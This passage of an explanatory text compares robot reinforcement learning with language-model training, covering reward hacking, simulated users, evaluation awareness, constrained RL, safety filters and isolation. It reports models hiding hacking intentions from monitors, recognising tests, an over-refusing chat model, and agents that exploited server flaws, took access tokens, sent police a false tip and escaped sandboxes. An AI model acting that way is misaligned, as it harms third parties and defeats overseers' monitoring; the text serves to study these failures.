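| The model passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones | Keep a second set of tests that combine features in ways the first set doesn't |
| The model succeeds at tasks that cannot be done honestly | Mix some impossible tasks into the evaluation |
| The reward jumps suddenly | Compare behaviour from just before and just after the jump |
| The policy moves away from the reference policy with no gain in held-out quality | Plot held-out scores against KL divergence |
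| The model looks for the grader instead of working on the task | Search its commands for attempts to find tests, answers or later versions of the code |

*SpecBench* measures hacking by the first of these signs. Its 30 programming projects range from a small file parser to a complete operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden ones. A gap can also come from honest mistakes in hard combinations of features, so concluding that the model cheated requires looking at the code.

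Automatic detectors are less dependable. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that try to flag a badly behaved policy by comparing its action probabilities with those of a trusted policy of moderate ability. The detectors' scores ranged from 45% to 89%, where 50% is guessing, and each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five problems. Comparing the states the policies visit might work better, for the same reasons it might for penalties, but Pan and colleagues didn't test this.

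Developers can look for evidence of reward hacking in a language model's written reasoning, which a walking robot doesn't produce. In 72% of the hacking episodes that Thaman examined, the model's reasoning explained the exploit, often describing it as a legitimate way to solve the problem. A second model can monitor such reasoning across many runs and flag suspicious ones. But Rogero reports that when developers made the monitor's judgment part of the reward, models learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking. Developers can avoid directly rewarding concealment by using the monitor only to find flaws in the environment and fixing them before training continues.

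## Testing whether gains hold outside training

A policy can exploit a flawed reward, but it can also fail with a sound one if its training environment differs from the one where people use it. Roboticists met this problem early because policies trained in simulators had to work on physical robots. Language models that only write text don't need simulated physics, but they also train on approximations of the tasks people use them for.

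### Where a simulator goes wrong

Friction is one of several causes of the sim-to-real gap. A foot carrying 100 newtons of weight can push sideways with up to 80 newtons before it slips on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but only 40 newtons if the coefficient is 0.4. A policy trained at 0.8 may push with 60 newtons, which would make the robot's foot slide on a floor with a coefficient of 0.4.

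Real robots also have delays, because reading a sensor, computing a command and building up torque in a motor all take time. If that adds up to 20 milliseconds while a knee turns at 5 radians per second, the knee has moved almost 6 degrees before the command takes effect. Sensors add noise too, and a real robot has to estimate its body's speed, which a simulator can give the policy exactly.

Training makes errors in the simulator more serious than they look, because the algorithm reinforces any movement that scores well, including movements that work only because of those errors.

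### Measuring the robot, or randomising around it

The direct remedy is to measure the real system and correct the simulator, as Hwangbo and colleagues did with ANYmal's actuators. When they assumed ideal actuators instead of using their recordings, the policy made the real robot's legs shake violently, probably because the simulator left out the actuators' delays.

*Domain randomisation* takes the opposite approach and accepts that the simulator will be wrong. The engineer lists uncertain properties, such as friction, mass and delay, and gives each a range. The simulator draws a new set of values μ for every run, and training maximises the average return over all of them:

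$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim p(\mu)}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[G_0\mid\theta,\mu]\,\big]$$

If the training ranges are wide enough, the real robot falls within them. But a policy trained to cope with both ice and rubber may walk too cautiously on either.

The classic demonstration is OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), in which a robot hand turned a block to one requested orientation after another. The team trained policies entirely in simulation, leaving out one kind of randomisation at a time, and counted how many orientations the real hand reached before it dropped the block or got stuck. Each policy had ten trials, with a maximum of 50 orientations per trial:

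| Randomised during training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 18.8 | 13 |
| Everything except sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Everything except physical properties | 3.5 | 2 |
| Everything except effects missing from the simulator, such as delays | 3.5 | 2 |
| Nothing | 1.1 | 0 |

Randomising physical properties and delays clearly mattered. The effect of randomising sensor noise is less certain, because the fully randomised policy's results ranged from 1 to 50 across trials. Training with randomisation also took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with 3 years without it.

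He, Gao and colleagues (2025) went back to measurement in *ASAP*, partly because randomisation can make a humanoid robot too cautious for fast movements. They recorded a real Unitree G1 running simulator-trained policies, then trained a network to adjust the simulated robot's actions until its movements matched the recordings. After further training in the corrected simulator, the policies followed the intended movements more closely on the real robot than before. But motors overheated and two robots were damaged while the team collected the recordings, so they corrected only the four ankle joints of the robot's 23 joints.

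### What stands in for the world when a model writes text

For a language model, four things play the simulator's part:

| Stand-in | What it represents | A typical mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | What people will ask | The problems are complete and clearly worded |
| Simulated user | The person in the conversation | It is more patient than people are |
| Test environment, often isolated for safety | Real files, websites and tools | It is tidier, and nothing changes unexpectedly |
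| Reward model or answer checker | Users' judgement of the result | It approves of things users wouldn't, or the reverse |

The second row matters most once a model holds conversations, because users' replies then determine what happens after each of its actions, as physics does for a robot. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison.

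The nearest equivalent of domain randomisation for language models is to train on many different environments. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek-AI generated more than 1,800 artificial environments for agents. RL in these environments improved the model on tool-use benchmarks that weren't part of the training, while RL on coding and search alone did not. This is good evidence that variety helps a model with unfamiliar tests, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the benchmarks were also artificial and some used simulated users.

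A roboticist also has an advantage in choosing the ranges. Friction, for example, is a single number that can be measured on a few floors. Nobody has a comparable scale for how people phrase a request, change their minds or leave out the important part, so a language model developer can generate thousands of environments and still miss what users do.

#### Customers who are too polite

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) borrowed the roboticists' term and measured the gap between simulated and real users. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop while a language model plays the customer. They kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same, but had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 language models in that role.

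The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The simulated customers made its work easier. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators also tended to give all the details at the start and to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas a person might complain.

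A simulator's errors vary by task and by user, so developers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulation overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, and it was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

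Models can be trained specifically to imitate users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants perform substantially worse with simulators trained on real conversations, which expose weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. But a lower score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent did worse with UserLM-8B, a simulator of this kind, than with people. They attribute this mainly to the simulator's trouble following its role, as it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

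Prompting didn't solve the problem either. When the team instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The trial covered only 50 tasks, but it suggests that making a model more realistic in one respect can make it less realistic in another, so developers need at least a sample of real users to check against.

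### Better scores that don't mean better behaviour

Roboticists have found that a more accurate simulator may not produce a better robot. In *model-based RL*, the system chooses actions using a dynamics model, a learned network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers train the dynamics model to predict accurately and hope that this will lead to good control.

Suppose a robot slips on one step in 100. Model A's prediction of the body's position is off by 1 centimetre on ordinary steps and 20 centimetres during a slip, so its average error is 1.19 centimetres. Model B is always off by 2 centimetres. Model A is more accurate on average, but Model B is far more useful during a slip, when the robot has to avoid falling.

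Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called this problem *objective mismatch* in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that a model's prediction accuracy was often a poor guide to how well a controller using it would perform. They also altered a trained model of a cart balancing a pole so that the controller did much worse, while the model's predictions stayed about as accurate.

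*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) applies the idea to RLHF, where three measures can diverge: how well the reward model predicts human choices, how much reward the policy earns, and how well the finished model does in evaluations or in use. Nobody has shown in general that a rising reward means the model is improving, though developers commonly assume it does. One of the paper's examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (that is, stop) a Linux process. A reward for caution had presumably taught it to avoid the word.

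Reward models usually agree with people on only 60% to 75% of held-out comparisons. It is tempting to conclude that a model with 75% agreement is better than one with 60%, but a lot depends on where the mistakes are. Take five possible responses to a prompt, from A, the best, to E, the worst, and two reward models:

| Response | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 4 | 5 |
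| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 |
| E (worst) | 5 | 4 |

Model 1's only mistake is to put E first, so it orders six of the ten pairs correctly. Model 2 orders five correctly. But a policy that fully maximises its reward will write E under model 1 and A under model 2. With ten responses, a reward model that put the worst one first and ordered the rest perfectly would be right on 36 of 45 pairs, or 80%. This mistake does little harm while the policy almost never writes the worst response, but it becomes serious when training makes that response common, which is how over-optimised proxies arise.

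#### Later measurements of the link

In 2025, Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning extremely slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy tends to write. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores further apart can produce a better policy in the same training time. The spread also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

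*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, found that a reward model's score on its benchmark was a good guide to how well the model picked the best of several finished responses. The score was a less reliable guide to PPO training, which gave worse results when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

Scores computed by a program can also differ from people's judgments. On τ-bench, the automatic reward depends on whether the database ends up in the expected state. Zhou and colleagues asked the people playing customers whether each conversation had succeeded. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these judgments may be wrong, since a person may not notice that a booking was changed incorrectly, and this version of the benchmark has known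 grading errors. But with this much disagreement, a gain in the automatic reward is weak evidence that customers would be happier.

### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's robot hand could adapt to the block it was holding because its policy had a memory. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could usually tell from that memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Roboticists want randomised training to produce this kind of adaptation. A language model also picks up clues about its situation, and it can infer from them that someone is testing it. If it then behaves differently, the test results won't carry over to ordinary use, however realistic the tasks are. Researchers call this problem *evaluation awareness*, and walking robots have no equivalent of it.

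*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked. The models saw 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. For a random pair with one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rank the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

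A model's ability to answer this question when prompted doesn't show that it would do so unprompted, or that the answer would affect its behavior. The writing style of the model in the transcript also affected the verdicts. Every judge, including those from other companies, rated transcripts by Claude models as more like real use than those by other models.

#### The latest rates

Evaluators often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research did this in six environments designed to tempt the model into deception or sabotage. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, with GPT-6 Astra writing the next turn and another model simulating the tools.

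Anthropic looked at its models' internal activity instead. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the resulting figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. They count transcripts in which internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice:

| Model and setting | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | Written reasoning | 50.6% |
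| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, second-highest effort | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, second-highest effort | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, replayed coding tasks | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| Original coding traffic, several models | Written reasoning | 0.76% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, automated audits | Internal activity | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, automated audits | Internal activity | 36% |

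How often models say they suspect they are being tested depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own environments. It notes that counting them gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise a test, because a model can do so without writing it down. The rate is rising in new models, however. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model.

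#### Whether awareness changes behaviour

It is harder to measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour than how often that awareness occurs. The most direct method is to suppress the internal signals associated with a test and run the test again, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misbehaviour rose in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

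Other results suggest smaller effects. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, but that its behaviour had so far changed only modestly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did, and another in which how often models recognised a test varied independently of how often they acted on it. A 43% rate of awareness therefore doesn't mean that 43% of the results are wrong. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic published the rate but didn't estimate how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

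A model may also behave worse if it believes that nothing is real, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the challenge, such as open-source software projects. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. The institute couldn't yet tell whether the model would have done the same to real targets.

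OpenAI's replayed tasks are a promising way to make tests harder to recognise, because they start from real work. When a judging model compared the original and replayed versions side by side, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%, so the improvement doesn't come only from runs in which Astra mentioned one, though it could still depend on awareness of testing that Astra didn't write down.

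The problem already stops some evaluators from drawing conclusions. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model for the same reason.

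### Gains that disappear when someone repeats the experiment

Some gains fail to hold up because they were mostly luck. An RL run depends on a *random seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator. The seed affects the initial weights and the actions the policy tries. Small differences at the start can grow, because a lucky early success produces better training data, which leads to further successes.

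In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the simulated runner HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like the results of different algorithms, and a standard statistical test found the difference significant. Many papers at the time compared algorithms on five runs or fewer. The team also found that public implementations of the same algorithm could perform very differently, so a paper that compared its own code with someone else's might be measuring programming details.

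Language-model researchers repeated the mistake, as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) showed by retesting published reasoning models under uniform conditions. Changing only the seed used to sample answers typically made scores on small benchmarks vary with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. Prompt format, sampling settings and even hardware also affected scores. In the retests, most of the RL methods gave only modest improvements, well below what their papers had reported.

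Simple arithmetic explains much of the variation. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 40% chance of answering each one correctly, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{30}}\approx 0.09$$

or 9 points, and a gain of 5 points from a single attempt at each question means very little. Averaging 16 attempts per question cuts this to about 2 points. But that removes only the luck in sampling answers. It doesn't show whether a second training run would do as well, or whether the gain would hold on 30 other questions.

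A model's score before RL can also be wrong. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked several widely shared papers and found that they often understated how well their models performed before RL. This can happen if the untrained model solves a problem but writes the answer in a format the checker doesn't accept. The paper then reports better reasoning when RL has only taught the model the format.

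A reader can trust a comparison much more if it reports:

- the results of every training run, with the number of seeds and the spread between them, instead of the best run;
- the number of test questions and of attempts at each, with a margin of error for the difference between the two methods;
- the starting model's score with the same prompt, token limit and answer checker, after as much effort to find good settings as the new method received;
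- which model played the user, and whether the ranking stays the same when people do a smaller set of the tasks, as Zhou and colleagues recommend;
- how often the model recognised the test, and how its behaviour changed when it did.

Repeated training is the hardest of these to afford. Developers can train a simulated runner ten times overnight, but one large language-model run may use up the whole budget, so they often have a single run to judge from. They can at least repeat the experiment on a smaller model and state plainly that the large result comes from one run. Gilbert and colleagues also recommend that developers keep updating such reports after release, because users change what they ask as they get used to a model, so the original test prompts gradually stop resembling what people type.

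## Limiting harmful actions during training and use

A robot learns by trying actions, and a single bad one can burn out a motor or injure someone nearby. Testing the finished policy cannot prevent harm during training, so roboticists often keep safety limits separate from the task reward.

If a robot's reward is a weighted sum of its speed and a penalty for collisions, a large enough gain in speed can outweigh the penalty, even for hitting a child.

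### A limit instead of a price

In *constrained RL*, the engineer defines a cost, such as the number of times per run that a motor exceeds its rated torque, and sets a limit d on its average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{total cost}]\le d$$

The usual method turns this back into a weighted sum but adjusts the weight during training. The policy learns from the reward minus λ times the cost. After each batch of runs, the algorithm updates λ, the *multiplier*:

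$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\text{cost}-d)\big)$$

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the robot can learn a slow gait (40 points and 1 motor overload per run), a brisk one (52 points and 4 overloads) or a fast one (60 points and 10 overloads). The limit is 5 overloads, η is 0.05 and λ starts at 1. If the policy always switches to the gait with the best score, the first three updates are:

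| Update | λ before | Best gait | Its score | Overloads | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Fast | 60 − 10 = 50 | 10 | 1.00 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | Fast | 60 − 12.5 = 47.5 | 10 | 1.25 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | Brisk | 52 − 6 = 46 | 4 | 1.50 − 0.05 × 1 = 1.45 |

After that, λ gradually falls until the fast gait scores higher again, which pushes λ back up. Over many updates, the overloads average 5 per run.

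A fixed penalty of 1.5 per overload would have produced the brisk gait from the start, but the designer would have had to find that number by trial and error. It would also stop working when the rest of the reward changed. If the team doubled the points for every gait, the fast one would score 120 − 15 = 105 and the brisk one 104 − 6 = 98, so the robot would go back to the fast gait and its 10 overloads. A multiplier would rise further to compensate, because with a constraint the designer sets the allowed number of overloads and training finds the penalty needed to meet it.

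However, λ rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit. In the example, the robot overloads its motors ten times per run for two rounds before its gait changes. The overloads are harmless in a simulator, but the delay makes the method a poor safeguard for learning on real hardware.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the multiplier method to language models. Training has to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, because a model that refuses every question is harmless but useless. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer was free of risk in 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but is also more harmful.

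Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harm rankings. Rankings fix only the differences between scores, so they can't show where harm begins. To set that threshold, the team used the safe-or-unsafe labels to compare every answer with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer has an 88% probability of being harmful if its cost is 2, and 12% if its cost is −2.

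Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. RL can't easily guarantee that, so the team constrained the average cost and added an adjustable margin. The average can still be below zero when some answers are bad. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8.

#### Results

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, through three rounds of labelling and training. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still made the model give harmful answers. On the team's test prompts, many of them written to provoke harm, the share of answers that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model's chess-style Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains mean that people would prefer its answers to Alpaca's about 89% of the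 time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

The new prompts and labels in each round probably account for some of the improvement. A comparison with fixed penalties better isolates the multiplier's effect. The team tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one aim but worsened the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 judged this comparison, and seven weights leave gaps in the range, so a well-chosen fixed weight might come closer to the multiplier's results.

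#### Later versions

Most follow-up work changes the constraint or how training enforces it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. It also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so a large multiplier shifts the balance towards safety without making the updates larger.

According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses the problem that an acceptable average can include bad answers. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of RL. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, so researchers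 disagree about whether the multiplier should be adjustable.

### Whether the limit just moves the problem

Constraints arguably leave part of the specification problem unsolved. The designer no longer has to choose how heavily to weigh harm against reward, but still has to define harm, and the policy can exploit flaws in a cost model just as it can in a reward model.

Dai and colleagues' figures partly support this objection. In the second and third rounds, the cost model misclassified the safety of about 15% of answers. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time. The multiplier, λ, can make such errors worse. If the policy learns to give harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe, the average cost falls, λ falls with it, and training puts less weight on safety when it should put more.

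Helpfulness and safety are easier to judge separately than together. When Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for a single overall preference, agreement was 61.7%. When they asked about each quality separately, agreement was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. A separate limit on harm is also easier to check, because the developer can count harmful answers without first deciding how much helpfulness would justify one.

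The reply is convincing for robots, because a motor's rated torque comes from its data sheet and a sensor can measure the load. It is only partly convincing for text, because although separating the questions made the labels somewhat more consistent, the resulting limit still applies to a network's estimate of harm.

### Overriding an action while recovery is possible

A constraint on average cost affects what a policy learns, while a *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes when it is running. The filter replaces any action that would lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

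Those states begin well before the failure itself. Suppose the walking robot approaches the top of a staircase at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second each second. It needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop. At 20 centimetres from the edge, it is still upright but can no longer avoid going over. At full speed, it moves 2 centimetres between decisions. If it is 26 centimetres from the edge, the filter has to brake immediately, because by the next decision the robot would be 24 centimetres away and unable to stop in time.

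Control theorists express this with a *margin* ℓ(s), which is the distance to failure and becomes negative once failure has happened. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that the best possible policy would encounter from there on:

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s)=\max_\pi\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

An ordinary return adds up rewards, so enough good moments can make up for a crash. This formula instead takes the lowest margin in the run, so a run with margins of 3, −1 and 2 has a safety value of −1. A state is recoverable if its safety value is at least zero.

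A filter also needs the value of each action, which an RL algorithm can learn from the rule

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'}Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\Big\}$$

where s′ is the next state. If the value of the proposed action is positive, the filter lets it through. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest value. The task policy therefore keeps control except when the next step would make recovery impossible.

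### Filters for language models

In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fernández Fisac proposed extending these filters to AI systems in general. They model the exchange between a person and an AI as a game that unfolds over time, and describe a filter that changes the AI's intended action only as much as needed to keep the outcome safe.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, built such a filter, called ReGuard, and tested it in simulation (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2025). They argue that most guardrails for language models classify the text instead of its consequences, and can respond to danger only by refusing. Refusing can itself be dangerous, since a language model that stops steering a car at speed can cause a crash.

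ReGuard is a language model with 1 billion parameters. In the main experiment it reads a written description of a vehicle's position and the obstacles around it, and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. Pandya and colleagues first let each safety policy drive the whole way:

| Policy | Reached the goal (%) | Failed (%) |
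|---|---|---|
| RL with exact positions instead of text | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Trained on a language model's safety verdicts | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7 | 68.2 |

Training on real outcomes clearly helped. But ReGuard recognised only 56% of the actions that led to failure, far too few for a filter on a real car, because it overestimated its ability to recover.

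The team then used ReGuard as a filter around three other language models, and it had the highest success rate with each. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, that they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. The retrained LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm. Its success rate was no better than with no guardrail.

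Giving the classifier a good recovery policy hardly helped. One such policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but it was of little use as a backup because the classifier gave a warning only when the car would hit something on the next step, which was too late to steer away.

#### Shopping and advice

In the shopping experiment, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. The margin was the budget minus the cart's total. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without extra training. ReGuard's base model, before the extra training, succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods, but general models may already handle some familiar limits well.

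In the third experiment, ReGuard gave written advice to a driver simulated by another language model. The team had given ReGuard the right manoeuvre, so it only had to word the advice persuasively. The advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver responded only to urgent-sounding warnings.

### Harm without a distance

These experiments work because the danger can be expressed as a number, such as a car's distance from an obstacle or the amount by which a cart is under budget. It is much harder to measure how close a conversation is to leading someone into a bad medical decision. The harm depends on who is reading, what else they know and what they do next, and the model may never receive this information.

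Calculating the safety value also requires predicting what happens after each action. Pandya and colleagues' method needs a simulator that reliably reports whether something went wrong, and they note that many agent tasks don't have one. Simulated users are a weak substitute when the danger depends on how a real person reacts. It is also unclear what a language model's fallback would be. A robot can usually brake, but a refusal, a vague answer or a referral to a doctor can each be the wrong response to someone in trouble.

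Language models that use tools are a more promising case because a program can count the money an agent spends, the files it deletes and the outside addresses it contacts, and can check a command before running it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a simple version already in use at the company, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping is a reasonable fallback in a test but would be riskier halfway through a bank transfer or a database update.

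### Agents that work around obstacles

A language-model agent explores by trying another command when one fails, which can take it much further from what its developers expected than a robot gets by varying its joint movements.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online analysis tool and found a flaw in a script on the server. It used the flaw to run commands on the server and finish the calculation. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to query data that the public normally pays for. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning the model works around a restriction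 instead of stopping.

Rewarding finished tasks encourages persistence, because training reinforces workarounds that succeed. Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that reward these workarounds, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

Other cases look more like misunderstandings of the situation. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A separate limit on harm would not have prevented these errors if the agent believed it was within the limit.

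In the best-known case, Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while producing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it more than two months later, and the department called the delay unacceptable. A list of prohibited actions covers only what its authors thought of, unlike a torque limit, which covers every way of overloading a motor.

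Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also tested new blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools stopped all of them. Stopping cases the developers already knew about is a minimum requirement, and the tools may not stop a different workaround.

### Training without the live internet

Roboticists normally run an untested policy in a simulator or on a real robot inside a cage. OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Each model runs with restricted privileges in a virtual machine, which separates it from the underlying computer, and a further barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the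 internet.

The models practise in what OpenAI calls an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web in which they can search, browse and use applications. It serves the same purpose as a robot simulator and has a similar weakness. Stored pages don't change and nobody receives the forms, so an agent that submits one by mistake may get no penalty, whereas a simulated robot that falls at least loses reward. Developers would have to add that penalty themselves. OpenAI says that training and most evaluations don't need the live internet, but an agent built for real websites will eventually have to use them.

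A walking policy gains nothing by escaping its cage, but an agent with strong hacking skills may find that escaping helps with its task. After July, OpenAI kept some connections open for functions such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's own agents, set to attack these services, found vulnerabilities in almost every one. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses to get out of its offline environment. OpenAI paused its frontier training until 1 October.

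Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its most capable hacking agents search for further weaknesses. According to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no easy way to reach the internet without alerting its monitors, but they did find ways to escape virtual machines and to pass messages to each other through the hardware. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that complete isolation isn't possible yet because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

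OpenAI therefore relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. Once staff and then customers use the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls. A robotics team similarly tests in a simulator first, then on a caged robot, and only then around people.

It also has an equivalent of the robot's emergency stop. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a central control room can halt a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, the walking robot would make 1,750 decisions, and an agent could send many requests to outside systems. Someone also has to notice the problem before giving the order, and stopping the model doesn't take back a message it has already sent.
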